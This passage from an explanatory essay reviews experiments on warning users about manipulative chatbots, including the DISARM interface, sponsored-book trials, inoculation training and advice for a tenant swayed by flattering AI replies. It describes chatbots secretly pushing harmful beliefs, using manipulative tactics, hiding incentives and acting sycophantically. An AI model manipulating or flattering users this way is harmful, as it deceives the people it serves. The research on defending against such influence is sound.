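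Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. It might therefore help users to remember that a chat system can have an aim, even if they can't tell what it is.

The 48% figure depends on the researchers' choice to convert each result to a percentage before combining them. When they combined the results in points instead, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average change of about 8 points among people who had no warning. That suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half, though the 8-point average is very uncertain. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured attitudes only straight after the conversation. Some people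 who had seen the warning may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had influenced them.

More detailed warnings during a conversation worked better in an experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful belief, for example about risky investments. Roughly half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could open a marked reply to see the phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those without it moved 15.3 points.

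This is close to the best such labels could do, because they were almost guaranteed to be right. The researchers had the chatbot plan its tactics before each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. A real user can't see a chatbot's plan, and an automatic detector would make many more mistakes. The experiment also can't show how much DISARM would put people off an honest chatbot, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative one.

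Even with these labels, people seldom challenged the chatbot's motives. Among 1,927 messages from people using DISARM, 40.5% contained no resistance, 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said, and only 4.6% questioned its motives. People who resisted less moved further towards the harmful belief. But a person who is already convinced has less reason to object, so this doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone.

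Warnings do not always help. In one of the book experiments, Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. The political warning, by contrast, gave people a reason to doubt the arguments themselves.

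A general warning could prompt the tenant to ask what the system had left out. It might not make her doubt the description of herself, because she had helped build it from her own memory. None of these experiments tested whether a warning works against an appeal to someone's identity.

### Training people in advance

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened version of a trick and explains how it works, so that they can recognise it later. In the online game Bad News, for example, players try to build a following by spreading misinformation. In a meta-analysis, Banas and Rains estimated that inoculation and forewarning increase resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 65th percentile.

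Training through games and videos can also help people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them generally more sceptical, according to a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. This matters because distrusting every appeal would make it hard for the tenants to keep their pledge.

One meta-analysis found that the protection from training begins to weaken within about two weeks. Research by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that training by text or video worked for about a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Repeating the training can make the protection last longer.

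Most of this research concerns misinformation, where people can learn to recognise a false claim or a misleading headline. The flattering guess may be the only false statement in the tenant's conversation, and she can't check it in a news archive. Training for her would have to show how a system can use a true memory and a sensible principle to support an act that doesn't follow from them. The invented dialogue might serve as a short lesson in this, but nobody seems to have tested such a lesson.

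### The advice on offer

The reader who described the sequence also suggested a solution, which was to "be reasonable and nonstupid i guess". Lopez's post, *How AI Manipulates*, has a more specific main rule, which is never to let others modify your self-image. She adds that this is probably too strong, and that people may sensibly break it in a trusted relationship or in therapy with a human. She also jokingly breaks it by telling readers that they are good rationalists who care about protecting their minds.

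Lopez's fuller advice is to know what kind of person you are and want to be, and to notice when somebody is trying to change that. She says people can still learn about themselves from others, but should do the rethinking away from the conversation. She presents this as common sense and points out that she isn't a psychologist. Nobody seems to have tested this advice.

This cue would help the tenant early, at the first guess, before she has remembered anything or agreed to a principle. But she may not notice that anyone is changing how she thinks of herself, because she found the memory herself and a new self-image can feel like one's own discovery. A more usable version might be to treat any new description of herself as a guess until she has checked it with someone who has known her for years.

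Reconsidering away from the conversation gives people time to look up facts, but it probably does less to undo the influence itself. Much of the effect of a single persuasive conversation can last for weeks, so a night's sleep would leave most of that intact. New information may not undo it either. In the book experiments, 30% to 39% of people kept their book when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept a book fell by only about five percentage points among those who had talked to a chatbot that promoted books.

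Those people reconsidered straight away, and many may simply have liked the book. A better test would let some people act on a chat system's suggestion immediately and make others wait a day. The petition trial could easily have included this comparison.

Asking again in a fresh chat is useful only if the second chat is independent of the first. Saved memory could carry over the idea that the tenant doesn't follow crowds, and an operator's hidden instructions would usually apply to every chat on the same service. A sycophantic system may also support whichever side she seems to favour. She could turn off saved memory, use a different company's system, and describe the dispute as though it were someone else's, then ask for the best case for leaving the campaign and the best case for staying. If the system argues for both with equal confidence, its confidence is little evidence for either choice.

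Two experiments tested something similar. In one of the conspiracy experiments, a second AI conversation undid the effect of the first, but it followed an admission that the first had misled people. The warden experiment also used a second model, but the researchers supplied it, so users didn't have to think to ask for one. In the DISARM experiment, 5.5% of messages asked for another point of view, but they went to the same manipulative chatbot, which could answer in whatever way suited its aim.

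The simplest advice is to tell one other person about the conversation, and Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments offer indirect support for it. Participants went along with a unanimous wrong answer about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person disagreed with the group. However, those participants faced pressure from a group, while a user is alone with a program. There seems to be no experiment on whether a friend or relative can talk someone out of a belief that a chat system has encouraged.

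A friend has one advantage over the warden, because she may know things that aren't in the conversation. She might remember that the tenant suggested the campaign, or that she joined it after weeks of thought. The tenant would get a more independent opinion by first describing the pledge, what the others expect of her and what she now plans to do. If she begins with the girl who knew better, her friend may start from the same flattering picture that the system used.
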